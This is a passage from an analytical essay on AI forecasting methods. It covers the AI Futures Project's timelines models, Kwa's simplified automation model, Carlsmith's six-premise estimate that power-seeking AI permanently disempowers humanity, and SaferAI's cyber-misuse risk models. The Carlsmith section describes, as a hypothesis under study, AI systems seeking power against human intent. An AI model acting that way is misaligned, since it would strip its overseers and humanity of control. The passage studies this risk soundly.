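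Errors of another kind moved the date most. The corrections prompted by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, along with a few smaller ones of the group's own, moved Lifland's median for the first method from August 2027 to November 2029. His probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The largest change, 13 months, came in the May update, which corrected the original model's assumption that software improves twice as fast if AI makes researchers twice as productive. That assumption ignores diminishing returns to research. The second-largest change, nine months, came from correcting the faulty multiplier.

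Most of the 27-month shift therefore came from one wrong equation and one line of code that didn't do what its author intended. Labeling every input would not have exposed either error. The critics found them because the AI Futures Project had published its code and offered to pay for corrections. It paid titotal and Johnson $500 each.

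## The AI Futures Model and an eight-parameter simplification

On 31 December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced the timelines model behind *AI 2027* with a new one, the AI Futures Model. Six weeks later Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, published a much smaller version in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*. Kwa counts 33 parameters in the AI Futures Model and 8 in his own. The two models give similar dates, but that doesn't necessarily mean each confirms the other.

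### Three stages

The AI Futures Model's first stage ends with an *Automated Coder*, an AI that can replace an AI company's entire coding staff while using 5% of the company's computing power. This is an easier milestone than the superhuman coder of the April 2025 model. The second stage ends when AI also matches the best human researchers in "research taste", the skill of choosing research directions, picking experiments and learning from them. In the last stage, AI improves itself until it nears the limits of intelligence.

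The date of the Automated Coder depends on a training requirement, as in Cotra's biological anchors, but the model derives the requirement from a benchmark instead of the brain. In the discussion of *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, a developer explains that the model converts METR's time-horizon trend from calendar time to effective compute, then extends it until the horizon reaches the length the forecaster thinks an Automated Coder needs. Lifland chose about 125 years and Daniel Kokotajlo chose 3. The effective compute at that point becomes the requirement. A logistic curve then gives the share of coding tasks AI can do at each lower level of effective compute, and automating those tasks speeds up research. The developer adds that the model uses time horizons only to set the requirement, and that biological anchors could have been used instead.

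After AI has automated research, the outcome depends on whether research taste improves faster than new ideas get harder to find. With Lifland's median inputs and only taste improving, each doubling of research speed takes 20% longer than the one before. That corresponds to returns to software research of about 0.8, below the threshold of 1 for an explosion. In 38% of simulations, the doublings get shorter instead.

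### Model output and personal forecast

The announcement warns that some parameter values are guesses, but the warning doesn't identify them. In the same discussion, Kwa complained that the number of parameters "requires me to trust whoever estimated the parameters" as well as the modelling choices.

The AI Futures Project is clearer about where the model stops and its forecasters' own judgement begins. Lifland published both.

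| | Model with Lifland's inputs | Lifland's own forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder, median | Late 2030 | Mid-2032 |
| Automated Coder, 90th percentile | 2062 | 2085 |
| Superintelligence within 1 year of the Automated Coder | 26% | 30% |
| Superintelligence within 3 years | 43% | 60% |

He moved the median later mainly to allow for undiscovered mistakes and for a possible shortage of training data, which the model leaves out. He had made a similar adjustment to the April model and was glad he had. He made takeoff faster because the model also leaves out AI that automates chip design, chip production and the wider economy. These reasons explain the direction of each adjustment, but he chose the sizes by judgement.

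Kokotajlo, by contrast, felt that an Automated Coder was closer than the model implied, but he suspected that his intuition was wrong and mostly went with the model. He kept the median of his own forecast at late 2029 and widened the range on both sides. In a later AI Futures Project explanation of why his and Kokotajlo's forecasts differ, Lifland names several parameters but guesses that the biggest difference outside the model is "a pure vibes-level difference" about how quickly coding agents will improve.

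### Where the five-year delay came from

With every input set to Lifland's median, the April 2025 model predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027. The new model predicts one in December 2031. The AI Futures Project breaks down the delay roughly as follows.

| Change | Delay | Source of the change |
|---|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before coding is fully automated | 2 years | A corrected equation, a corrected bug and a different curve |
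| New parameter values | 1 year | Slower growth in 80% horizons than expected (0.6 years), and revised estimates |
| Slower growth in compute and staff | 1 year | Revised projections |
| Research now needs compute for experiments | 1 year | An added input |

About three of the five years of delay came from changes to the equations, and only 0.6 years came from time horizons growing more slowly than the old inputs predicted. Even that figure excludes Claude Opus 4.5's strong result at 50% reliability. Some of the delay was already known from the corrections to the April model.

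The size of the delay depends on which version of the old model one starts from. It is 3.25 years when measured from the exponential version's forecast of September 2028. In either case, the April model's Monte Carlo simulation could not have accounted for the shift, because it varied the inputs but not the equations, which the group later changed. The new model gives a 9% chance that a superhuman coder arrives before the old model's median date.

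### How the horizon assumptions move the date

The new model still assumes that each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last, the assumption that caused most of the argument over the old model. The *doubling difficulty growth factor* sets how much easier. At 0.9, each doubling needs a 10% smaller increase in log effective compute than the one before, and at 1 the horizon grows exponentially with log effective compute.

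When Kokotajlo tried a purely exponential trend and kept his other inputs fixed, the arrival date for the Automated Coder moved five years later, to 2034. When he also assumed that the horizon doubles every four months, as it seemed to have done recently, the date became 2030. In METR's note, Kwa reports that changing the growth factor alone can move the date from 2028 to 2049. This sensitivity was one of his main reasons for building a model without time horizons.

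A rough calculation shows why the factor matters so much. Going from a horizon of half an hour to 125 working years takes about 19 doublings. In December, both forecasters used a median of 5.5 months for the first doubling. With that value, and with effective compute growing at its present rate, all 19 take about 4 years if the factor is 0.9 and 8.7 years if it is 1. The model lengthens the 8.7 years further because it assumes that growth in compute will slow.

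Other horizon inputs can have the same effect. One of the model's developers raised the growth factor to 0.99 and got an Automated Coder in January 2040. Raising the present doubling time to 9.5 months instead gave December 2039. Superintelligence followed about four years later in both runs, because the horizon inputs affect the rest of the model only through the effective compute that an Automated Coder requires. If coding automation came late, no one could tell from the date alone which of these inputs had been wrong.

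As in the April model, the choice of one input can also change how another should be interpreted. Kokotajlo doubted that he should have kept the horizon requirement fixed in his exponential test, because anyone who prefers an exponential needs to interpret the horizon differently and probably needs a different requirement.

One commenter on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* raised a related objection. If horizons rise sharply at some level of effective compute because METR's scale stretches there, the rise reflects how the scale relates to capability. It need not mean that AI can replace programmers at a lower level of effective compute than expected. A developer replied that a very long horizon is direct evidence of an Automated Coder. That is reasonable if the horizon measures the same skills at every length, but METR has no tasks long enough to check.

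Another commenter questioned the conversion from calendar time to effective compute, arguing that a similar forecast for semiconductors in 1990, based on investment, would have done worse than a straight line against time. A reply cited a 2013 comparison of 62 technologies by Nagy and colleagues, in which cumulative production predicted costs only slightly better than time did, because production had usually grown exponentially over time. The choice between time and compute has mattered little for AI so far because compute has also grown exponentially, but it will matter if compute growth slows, as it does in both the AI Futures Model and Kwa's version.

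### Kwa's equations

Kwa's model follows the share *f* of AI research tasks that AI can do. It has two equations:

*S′* = (*L* ÷ (1 − *f*))^*α* × *C^ζ* × *S*^(1 − *β*)

*f* = 1 ÷ (1 + (*E* ÷ *CS*)^*v*)

*S* is the efficiency of software and *S′* is how fast it is rising. *L* is the number of human researchers and *C* is compute, so *CS* is effective compute. As in Davidson's model, dividing *L* by 1 − *f* reflects the assumption that people concentrate on the tasks AI cannot do. The exponents *α* and *ζ* set how much extra labour and compute help, and a higher *β* makes improvements become harder to find more quickly. *E* is the effective compute at which AI can do half of all research tasks. The second equation has the same S-shape as METR's success curve, and *v* sets its steepness.

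| Input | Value |
|---|---|
| Growth of software efficiency in January 2026 | 5-fold a year |
| Share of tasks automated in January 2026 | 25% to 50% |
| Slowness of automation, 1/*v* | 1.5 to 4.2 |
| Difficulty of further improvement, *β* | 0.3 to 1 |
| Labour's share of the returns, *α* ÷ (*α* + *ζ*) | 0.12 to 0.35 |
| Combined returns, *α* + *ζ* | 0.8 to 1 |
| Human researchers | Doubling yearly until 2029, then 10% growth a year |
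| Compute | 2.6-fold a year until 2029, then slowing from 2-fold in 2030 to 1.25-fold in 2058 |

Kwa calls these values "basically educated guesses from other AI timelines models and asking around" and says the whole project took about 15 hours. This description identifies the inputs as guesses more clearly than the AI Futures Model's general warning does, partly because there are so few inputs to describe.

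Kwa made three assumptions that he considers conservative. His model does not use horizons, so they cannot accelerate. The share of research tasks that AI automates approaches 100% but never reaches it, whereas the AI Futures Model's curve for coding approaches 105% and so crosses 100%. No amount of work on automated tasks can make up for a shortage of work on the others. He also made one less conservative change, letting compute replace labour somewhat more easily.

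The note gives the median date for automating 99% of AI research as late 2032 in its introduction but as mid-2032 further down. Kwa puts little weight on the exact date.

### A version for pen and paper

If growth stays constant, the second equation is enough for a forecast. Software efficiency grows 5-fold a year and compute 2.6-fold, so effective compute grows 13-fold, and its natural logarithm rises by 2.57 a year. The odds that AI can do a given task, *f* ÷ (1 − *f*), equal (*CS* ÷ *E*)^*v*. These odds are 1 when *f* is 50% and 99 when it is 99%, and the natural logarithm of 99 is 4.60. The wait is therefore

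years from 50% to 99% = 4.60 × (1/*v*) ÷ 2.57

| 1/*v* | Growth in effective compute that takes automation from 50% to 73% | Years from 50% to 99% | Years from 25% to 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 4.5-fold | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 2.85 | 17-fold | 5.1 | 6.3 |
| 4.2 | 67-fold | 7.5 | 9.3 |

Across Kwa's ranges for these two inputs, 99% automation arrives between late 2028 and spring 2035. Nothing in the table comes from measuring how automation rises with effective compute.

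The constant-growth shortcut ignores how automated research speeds up further research, as well as slowing compute growth and the increasing difficulty of improving software. With every input at the middle of its range, it gives a date around September 2031. Solving both equations step by step with the same values gives roughly the start of 2033, so the two slowing effects outweigh the speedup from automated research. Removing AI's contribution to research would delay the date by less than another year.

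In Kwa's model, labour's share of the returns has only a modest effect on the forecast date, because compute is also growing quickly. Forecasters nevertheless disagree about how much speeding up researchers' work would accelerate AI progress. According to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, AI progress would double if researchers' work went about 5 times faster. The AI Futures Model implies that doubling would take a speedup of about 8 times, and Anthropic's statements imply a far larger one.

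### What Kwa's sensitivity test leaves out

Kwa tested each input by plotting the median date against it while drawing the other inputs at random from their ranges. This is better than Davidson's ranking, which held the others fixed. High *β* and high 1/*v* delayed automation the most. A *β* of 0.9 moved the median to 2034, and a 1/*v* above 3.6 moved it to 2036.

However, the note gives a single value, 5-fold, for the growth of software efficiency and uses fixed schedules for compute and staff. Kwa names the measurement of algorithmic progress as one of the two key uncertainties behind timelines (the other is how effective compute relates to automation), but the test leaves it out. Hobbhahn found the same gap in Cotra's model. In the pen-and-paper version, replacing 5-fold growth with the 2.7-fold estimate of Ho and colleagues lengthens the central wait from 5.1 to 6.7 years, and using 10-fold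 growth shortens it to 4.0 years.

This makes one of Kwa's conclusions look too strong. He thinks any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress hits a wall or somebody deliberately slows it. He acknowledges that his own ranges allow later dates when automation is slow and improvements get hard to find. By "a wall" he means something like slower growth in compute and staff around 2030, with no new methods to compensate. A forecaster with later dates would predict something close to that, so Kwa concedes much of the disagreement by making this exception.

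Kwa wanted to run the model on years before 2026, but thinks this is probably not feasible. AI did very little AI research before 2025, so past data contain hardly any of the effect the model is meant to describe.

### How much the agreement is worth

Kwa concludes that the AI Futures Model's results are "fairly robust to simplifications". The comparison supports a limited version of this claim. He removed time horizons, accelerating horizon growth and the separate treatment of research taste, and still got a date in the early 2030s, so a reader who rejected the AI Futures Model only because its horizon curve seemed arbitrary has a reason to reconsider. But the dates refer to different events. Lifland's late 2030 is for coding alone, while Kwa's 2032 is for 99% of all AI research tasks.

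Kwa's simplified model tests only the parts of the AI Futures Model that it removes. Both models reduce AI progress to effective compute, use a logistic curve to convert effective compute into automation, and assume the same kind of diminishing returns to research. Kwa also chose his compute schedule after 2030 to approximate the AI Futures Model's, and took other values partly from existing timelines models. If a shortage of training data held AI back, or if the last tenth of research tasks proved far harder than a logistic curve implies, both models would be wrong in the same direction.

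The simplification also did not settle the question whose answer could move the date from 2028 to 2049. Kwa's model has no growth factor, but it still has to link progress in AI to the automation of real work, and it now does so through *v*. Kwa suspected that direct measurements of AI's usefulness would give a better estimate of this link than time horizons can. In February 2026 those measurements barely existed, and the narrower range of dates came from the range he chose for 1/*v*.

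### The AI Futures Project's 2026 updates

New data moved the AI Futures Project's forecasts back towards earlier dates in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026). Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The group had switched to METR's enlarged task suite and added results for new AI models, including Claude Opus 4.6. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5.

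Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon required for an Automated Coder from 3 years to 1 year, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The requirement is still an assumption, although an observation prompted the change. Lowering it removes 1.6 doublings, which would take at most about six months at his new pace, so most of the shift in his median had other causes.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project acknowledged "huge weaknesses" in relying on time horizons, since it is unclear whether any finite horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder. It added two other ways to set the requirement. One extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue. The other, which the forecasters trust most, uses *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. The simplest version assumes that (uplift − 1) doubles at a steady pace until uplift reaches the level of an Automated Coder.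 Kokotajlo's medians are an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of 5 months, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. The table shows how changing one of these values affects the forecast wait.

| Inputs | Months to an Automated Coder |
|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | 21 |
| Final uplift of 32, as in the full model | 25 |
| Doubling every 3.5 months | 15 |
| Present uplift of 1.04 | 44 |

The final uplift has little effect, which is an advantage over the horizon requirement. Today's uplift matters much more. Kokotajlo considers 1.04 roughly a lower bound, based on a METR study that probably underestimated the effect. The doubling time is uncertain too. Surveys of Anthropic's staff gave an uplift of 1.25 in September 2025 and 4 in the spring of 2026, which implies a doubling every two months, or every 3.5 months after correcting for an unusually strong new model. But the two figures aren't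 directly comparable, because the earlier one is a median among heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool and the later one is a geometric mean. Kokotajlo chose 5 months partly in deference to colleagues who thought the trend was slower.

In Kwa's model, uplift is 1 ÷ (1 − *f*), so (uplift − 1) equals *f* ÷ (1 − *f*), the same odds as in the pen-and-paper version. The AI Futures Project had arrived at nearly the same equation. Kwa's estimate can therefore be compared directly with Kokotajlo's. With steady growth in effective compute, Kwa's range for 1/*v* implies that these odds double every 5 to 14 months, with about 9 in the middle. Kokotajlo's 5 months is at the fast end. Part of the difference may be because his figure covers only coding, which AI is automating sooner than the rest of research.

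All three methods in the August update gave similar dates for the Automated Coder, and Kokotajlo took this as some reason for more confidence. The methods use separate data, which supports that view. But each is used only to estimate the effective compute requirement, and all three share the rest of the model. The same people guessed the inputs for every method. The group admits that it may have been "subconsciously biased to confirm our existing views", and that Lifland saw the simple uplift model's results before he set his uplift inputs.

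The update also corrected the description of the group's forecasts, which are now conditional on progress going as fast as is technically feasible. The documentation had implied that they allowed for non-technical slowdowns such as government intervention, but some forecasters had explicitly assumed there would be none. Readers therefore had reason to take Lifland's mid-2032 date as a forecast of what would actually happen, although nobody had settled whether it was one. The AI Futures Project had published no newer timelines update by late November.

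### Kwa's estimate from Anthropic's code

Anthropic reported that its contributors merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) then asked how much faster this made Anthropic's researchers overall. If coding used to take half their time and AI helps with nothing else, the standard economic formula gives an overall speedup of 8^0.5, or about 2.8 times.

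He then checked whether the estimate depends on how easily code can replace other research work. It rises only from 2.75 to 2.91 as the elasticity of substitution goes from 0.5 to 2. This is partly a coincidence, because the effect of the elasticity nearly cancels when output rises by a factor close to *e*², or about 7.4.

The assumed 50% share of time is less well supported. Kwa based it on what people he asked found reasonable, and kept it fixed while noting that a more thorough analysis should vary it. The formula gives 1.9 with a share of 30% and 4.3 with 70%, so the estimate is sensitive to this share, though it is robust to the assumption Kwa tested. AI may also write longer code for the same job. Kwa adjusted for this with a rough figure from an earlier METR trial, allowed for AI helping less with high-stakes code, and got a range of 1.84 to 2.08. His overall estimate was about 2.5,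 and he states at the top of the note that others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

His February model implies an uplift of about 1.8 for that quarter at the middle of its ranges. The July estimate is higher and also uses a more demanding definition, since making every researcher 2.5 times faster is worth more than hiring 2.5 times as many. Taken at face value, it suggests that automation at Anthropic was further along, or rising faster, than the February model's mid-range values imply. As of early November, Kwa had not posted a revised version of that model.

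## Carlsmith's estimate of existential risk: a product of judgements

The forecasts discussed so far all use at least one measured trend, such as growth in compute. Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, had no comparable data when estimating the probability that AI permanently takes power from humanity in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He broke the argument for that outcome into six premises, gave each a probability by judgement, and multiplied them to get about 5% by 2070.

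### Six premises and their product

The argument concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand what gaining power over people would achieve. Carlsmith worries that such a system may seek power even though nobody intended it to, because power helps with almost any goal. Philosophers call this idea instrumental convergence.

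Each probability after the first assumes that all the earlier premises are true.

| Premise (by 2070) | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
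| Some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| The loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning it drastically reduces the value of humanity's possible futures | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith explains each number in a few paragraphs at most. His 65% for feasibility draws on expert opinion, his own opinion, and forecasting work at Open Philanthropy, where Cotra had published her report the year before. His 40% for the third premise reflects his uncertainty about whether training can remove most tendencies to seek power. On the last premise, he admits, "I haven't thought about this one very much".

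In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the total to more than 10%, in a note that doesn't give new figures for the premises. Raising both 40% figures to 56% would bring the total above 10%, and so would raising the fifth premise alone to 78%. He had told one reviewer he was thinking of revising the fifth, because a world that suffers a trillion dollars of damage from power-seeking AI may be more likely to lose control completely than he had assumed.

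### Ten percentage points either way

Few people could defend 40% against 50% for any of these premises. Adding ten percentage points to every premise, with the last capped at 100%, gives

0.75 × 0.90 × 0.50 × 0.75 × 0.50 × 1.00 = 0.127

Subtracting ten points from each gives

0.55 × 0.70 × 0.30 × 0.55 × 0.30 × 0.85 = 0.016

Raising the probabilities of all six premises by ten points, with the 95% premise capped at 100%, increases the estimate to 12.7%, about two and a half times the original. Lowering them all by ten points reduces it to 1.6%, less than a third of the original. Changing one premise at a time would miss most of this range. Raising either of the 40% premises by ten points has the largest effect of any single increase, and it brings the estimate only to 6.4%.

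Carlsmith ran a similar test with his own low and high values and got a range of about 1% to 40%. Drawing the premises' probabilities at random from ranges narrowed this somewhat, but he notes that such sampling misses some correlations between the premises. He also reports that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind.

### What the reviewers answered

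Open Philanthropy invited reviews of the report and published twelve sets of answers. The philosopher David Thorstad gave the lowest overall estimate, 0.00002%, and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gave the highest, more than 77%. In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment asked 21 superforecasters about the same premises. The table compares their medians with Carlsmith's numbers and those of four reviewers: Thorstad, Ben Garfinkel, Lifland and Kokotajlo.

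| | Feasible | Incentives | Alignment hard | Major damage | Loss of power | Catastrophe | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Superforecasters | 80% | 90% | 58% | 25% | 5% | 40% | 1% |
| Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
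| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |

The superforecasters gave higher probabilities than Carlsmith to the first three premises and much lower probabilities to the rest. Carlsmith lowered his estimate only a little, because he did not find their written arguments very persuasive and considered the last premise largely a question of ethics, where a forecasting record is weak evidence of good judgement.

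### How multiplying steps can mislead

In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares argues that multiplying the probabilities of a series of steps pushes the estimate down. People who want to seem reasonably uncertain tend to give each step a probability near 50%. Six steps at 50% multiply to about 1.6%, and three multiply to 12.5%. Carlsmith's 5% falls between the two, so Soares suspects that it mostly reflects the number of steps.

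A related error is to forget that each probability assumes the earlier steps have happened. For example, a forecaster might consider two worlds equally likely. In one, society handles AI badly and each of six steps has a 90% chance of happening. In the other, each has a 10% chance. Taken alone, every step has a 50% chance, and multiplying those chances gives 1.6%. The true probability is the average of 0.9^6 and 0.1^6, which is about 27%. To reach it by multiplying, the forecaster would have to put the second step at 82% once the first had happened, the third at 89%, and the rest at about 90%, because each step that happens is evidence of being in the bad world. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, makes a similar point about another layered model of AI risk, where the relationships between the layers make disaster more likely than it first appears for someone with no reason to favour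 any answer.

The reviews contain some evidence of this effect. Kokotajlo's six answers multiply to 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%. The superforecasters' medians multiply to about 0.2%, but they gave 1% when asked for the overall probability. However, a product of medians need not equal the median of the products. Soares got 77% from three steps and 69% from six, and thought even the 77% was too low. These gaps show that the two ways of asking give different answers, but not which answer is closer to the truth.

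Carlsmith had listed both problems himself. He also wrote a version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again gives about 5%. The agreement is weak reassurance, since he tried to keep his answers consistent and admits he had become used to thinking in six steps. His better reply is that merging steps can hide how much has to go wrong. In his exchange with Soares, he uses the example of a prediction that someone will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats them. Anyone judging that prediction should multiply the probabilities of its steps. He thinks the AI argument needs at least three separate claims, namely that advanced AI arrives, that aligning it is hard, and that people fail to do so. Reasonable people can be unsure of each for different reasons.

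The premises can also leave out routes to the same disaster. Someone might deploy a dangerous system by accident, or build one out of curiosity without any strong incentive. Carlsmith accepts that the product of his probabilities is therefore a lower bound and would add a percentage point or two, but he doubts that the missing routes account for most of the risk. Soares also expects some risk from them, mainly from accidental deployment, but most of the difference between Carlsmith's 5% and Soares's 77% comes from the probabilities they assign to the premises.

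### Treating the probabilities as uncertain

Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, argued that forecasters should look at the whole spread of possible answers instead of a single product. Bates, who has a background in health economics and posts on the Effective Altruism Forum as Froolow, surveyed 42 readers of that forum and two related sites. Bates based the questions on Carlsmith's premises but removed the 2070 deadline and separated out deliberate misuse of AI. A simulation then picked one respondent's answer to each question at random, multiplied the answers, and repeated this 5,000 times.

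About half the results were below 3%, while around 5% were 50% or higher. The results are lopsided because a high answer can't make up for a low one. Four steps at 60% and one at 10% multiply to 1.3%, and further steps can't raise that figure because each multiplies it by at most one. Bates summarised the results with a headline estimate of 1.6% and concluded that the world is probably low-risk.

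The simulation draws each answer independently, which is doubtful because someone pessimistic about one premise is often pessimistic about others. A commenter gave the example of one forecaster who puts every step at 10% and another who puts every step at 99%. Their overall probabilities are about one in a million and 94%, which average 47%. Mixing their answers step by step, as the simulation does, gives an average of only 2.6%. Bates called this the strongest argument against the method, then recalculated with each respondent's answers kept together.

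| | Ordinary mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| Answers mixed between respondents | 9.6% | 1.6% |
| Each respondent's answers kept together | 17.3% | 2.3% |

Mixing the answers lowers both figures. The choice of average matters much more.

### Mean or median

The headline figure of 1.6% is a geometric mean of odds, which is found by multiplying the odds together and taking a root, instead of adding the probabilities and dividing. Like the median, it gives much less weight than the ordinary mean to a few very high risks. When the draws for each step are independent, the mean of the products equals the product of the means, so uncertainty about each step does not lower the mean. The survey's mean answers multiply to nearly 10%, almost the same as the simulation's mean of 9.6%, so the "dissolving" comes from using a different average.

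For a decision about a single future, the ordinary mean is usually the right average to use. Suppose a bet wins $80 if two coins both land heads and loses $20 otherwise. One coin is fair, and the other lands heads either 2% or 98% of the time, with equal chances. The probability of winning is then either 1% or 49%. Someone who doesn't know which it is should use the mean, 25%, and accept the bet. If they used the geometric mean of odds, they would get about 9% and turn down a good bet.

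The median has a similar weakness. For Carlsmith's twelve public reviewers, the median is just under 3% and the mean is about 17%. The median would stay the same if the five most worried reviewers became certain of catastrophe. But Soares and Kokotajlo alone contribute about 70% of the mean, and using it for a decision assumes that all twelve reviewers deserve equal trust. Several commenters preferred the geometric mean for combining people's forecasts, where it has done well in tests, and the ordinary mean for acting on the result.

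Bates only weakly preferred the geometric mean and cared more about the spread. If the risk is either very low or very high, finding out which could be very useful. In the simulation, one of the best indicators was the answer to Carlsmith's fifth premise, whether power-seeking AI could go on to disempower humanity. That makes the premise a sensible subject for research, although its high ranking depends on how 42 particular people disagreed.

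### Turning the steps into a race

Writing again as Froolow, Bates later used the same survey to test the structure of the argument. Carlsmith's premises cover the steps that must all occur for AI to cause a catastrophe, but not the possibility that something else happens first. In the new model, the outcome depended on whether an AI catastrophe, a complete solution to the alignment problem, or an unrelated disaster such as nuclear war came first. The model kept the probability of each step fixed and drew the dates from the survey.

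The risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI fell from 9.8% to 6.7%. The respondents' median date for such a catastrophe was 2054 to 2057, and their median date for solving alignment was 2060, so in a model that used only medians the solution would always arrive too late. But about a fifth of the respondents expected the solution first, and it came first in some simulated races, which explains part of the fall. Another part came from races in which a different disaster happened before the AI one.

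The headline figures of 1.6% and 6.7% are different kinds of average, so comparing them directly makes the first analysis look far more important than it is. By the ordinary mean, making the probabilities uncertain left the risk unchanged, while changing the model's structure reduced it by about a third. That reduction depends on the assumption that a solution arrives all at once and cuts the risk to zero. Froolow acknowledges that money or expertise might limit progress on alignment more than time does, and does not consider the new model better than Carlsmith's in every respect.

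A different structure can also raise the estimate. Soares sketches an argument in which humanity needs three things to survive: at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem, and a competent research culture. With illustrative probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, the chance of survival is 22.5% and the chance of disaster is 77.5%. Soares had objected that disaster might happen without all six of Carlsmith's premises, and Carlsmith similarly objected that humanity might survive without all three of these conditions. Both arguments make the outcome that requires every condition to hold appear unlikely.

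### What the labels achieved

Carlsmith calls his numbers subjective and "highly-unstable", asks readers to hold them very lightly, and invites them to substitute their own. He gives numbers because a phrase like "significant risk" makes disagreement harder to find. With numbers, readers can see where he and Thorstad disagree. Carlsmith's estimate is more than 200,000 times Thorstad's, and most of that difference comes from two premises. Their probabilities differ by a factor of 400 on whether alignment is hard and by a factor of 80 on whether humanity loses power.

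Thorstad (2026) has since made the first of those disagreements more specific. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* argues that the case for power-seeking AI needs a strong version of instrumental convergence, and that none of the leading defences of instrumental convergence establishes one. A reader who accepts this knows which of Carlsmith's numbers to lower, but the argument doesn't determine whether it should be 10% or 0.1%.

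In cyber risk models, benchmark results can replace some of the experts' guesses. Carlsmith's readers have nothing similar to check his 40% against, so his labels help them find disagreements but not settle them. The labels also help only when the premises are reported with the total. Carlsmith gave his revised total of more than 10% without the premises, so readers cannot tell which of his judgements had changed.

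## Cyber risk models that combine benchmark data with expert estimates

Models of AI-assisted cybercrime multiply a series of inputs, as Carlsmith did, but some of those inputs can come from records of past attacks and tests of what AI can do. Murray, Barrett and colleagues at SaferAI, which studies AI risk management, set out a method for building such models in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025). *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine scenarios, ranging from email fraud by amateurs to espionage by leading states.

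Every scenario uses the same equation:

yearly harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

An "attacker" can be a gang of ten people. The chance of success is found by multiplying the probabilities of completing each step of the attack, given that the previous step worked. The modellers first estimate the harm without AI. They then estimate how each input would change if criminals had full access to an AI of a given ability. The modellers define that ability by the hardest benchmark task the AI can solve. A Monte Carlo simulation turns these estimates into a range of yearly harm.

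### The baseline without AI

The study lays out one baseline in full, for gangs that attack small and medium-sized businesses with ransomware (software that locks a victim's data until the victim pays). The best guesses are 10 gangs, 200 attempts per gang per year, a 6.4% chance that an attempt succeeds and $0.8 million of damage per success. Multiplying these gives about $102 million of damage a year.

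No source counts gangs of this kind. The modellers knew that one large ransomware business had about 190 partners, and assumed 700 across the industry. They assumed about 200 of these were gangs of the right size, then multiplied that number by three shares, such as the share that target smaller businesses. The shares were based largely on industry surveys. The surveys conflicted on one share, and the modellers used the figure that was easiest to apply. This gave an estimate of 10 gangs, with a range of 1 to 40.

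The modellers estimated the number of attempts from a gang's working capacity (150), from past successes (350) and from how often a gang needs income (400). They settled on 200, with a range of 75 to 500. Multiplying the low ends of the two ranges gives 75 attacks a year and multiplying the high ends gives 20,000, before accounting for uncertainty about success or damage. Most of these numbers draw on incident data, but few are measurements.

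Two checks lend the baseline some support. First, if everyone in the industry earned as much as these gangs, yearly ransoms would total about $600 million, reasonably close to the $813 million that one firm reported for 2024. This check covers only a fifth of the modelled harm, because the rest is victims' recovery costs. Second, the modellers sent twelve probabilities to a cybersecurity expert after secretly falsifying three of them, along with the reasons for those three, and the expert objected to all three.

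The full model draws on several kinds of source.

| Input | Source |
|---|---|
| Attackers, attempts and damage without AI | Incident reports, surveys and court records, joined by assumptions |
| Chance of success at each step without AI | Modellers' judgement, informed by surveys and reviewed by one expert |
| Ability of current AI | Benchmark results |
| Effect of AI on small-business ransomware | Panel of nine experts and, separately, a language model |
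| Effect of AI in the other eight scenarios | Language model, with one expert looking for implausible values |

### From a benchmark score to a level of ability

The study uses two benchmarks. Cybench consists of puzzles from hacking competitions, ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve them. BountyBench uses real software flaws for which companies had offered rewards. It has no reliable measure of difficulty, so the modellers had a language model rank its 47 tasks in four ways and then combined the rankings.

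The modellers then convert an AI's results into a single level of ability. The best AI on BountyBench had solved five tasks, ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st in difficulty, and these ranks add up to 113. The modellers treated this AI as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks and nothing harder, because the ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105 and including the 15th would take the sum past 113. The AI had actually failed twelve of those 14 tasks and solved three much harder ones.

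Murray and colleagues call this procedure imperfect. They also point out that the AI had three tries at each task and that the public leaderboard lacked newer AI models. Allowing three tries overstates the ability of the best AI, while leaving out newer models understates it. The experts, however, were answering questions about an AI that solves a task more than nine times out of ten.

### From a level of ability to a real-world effect

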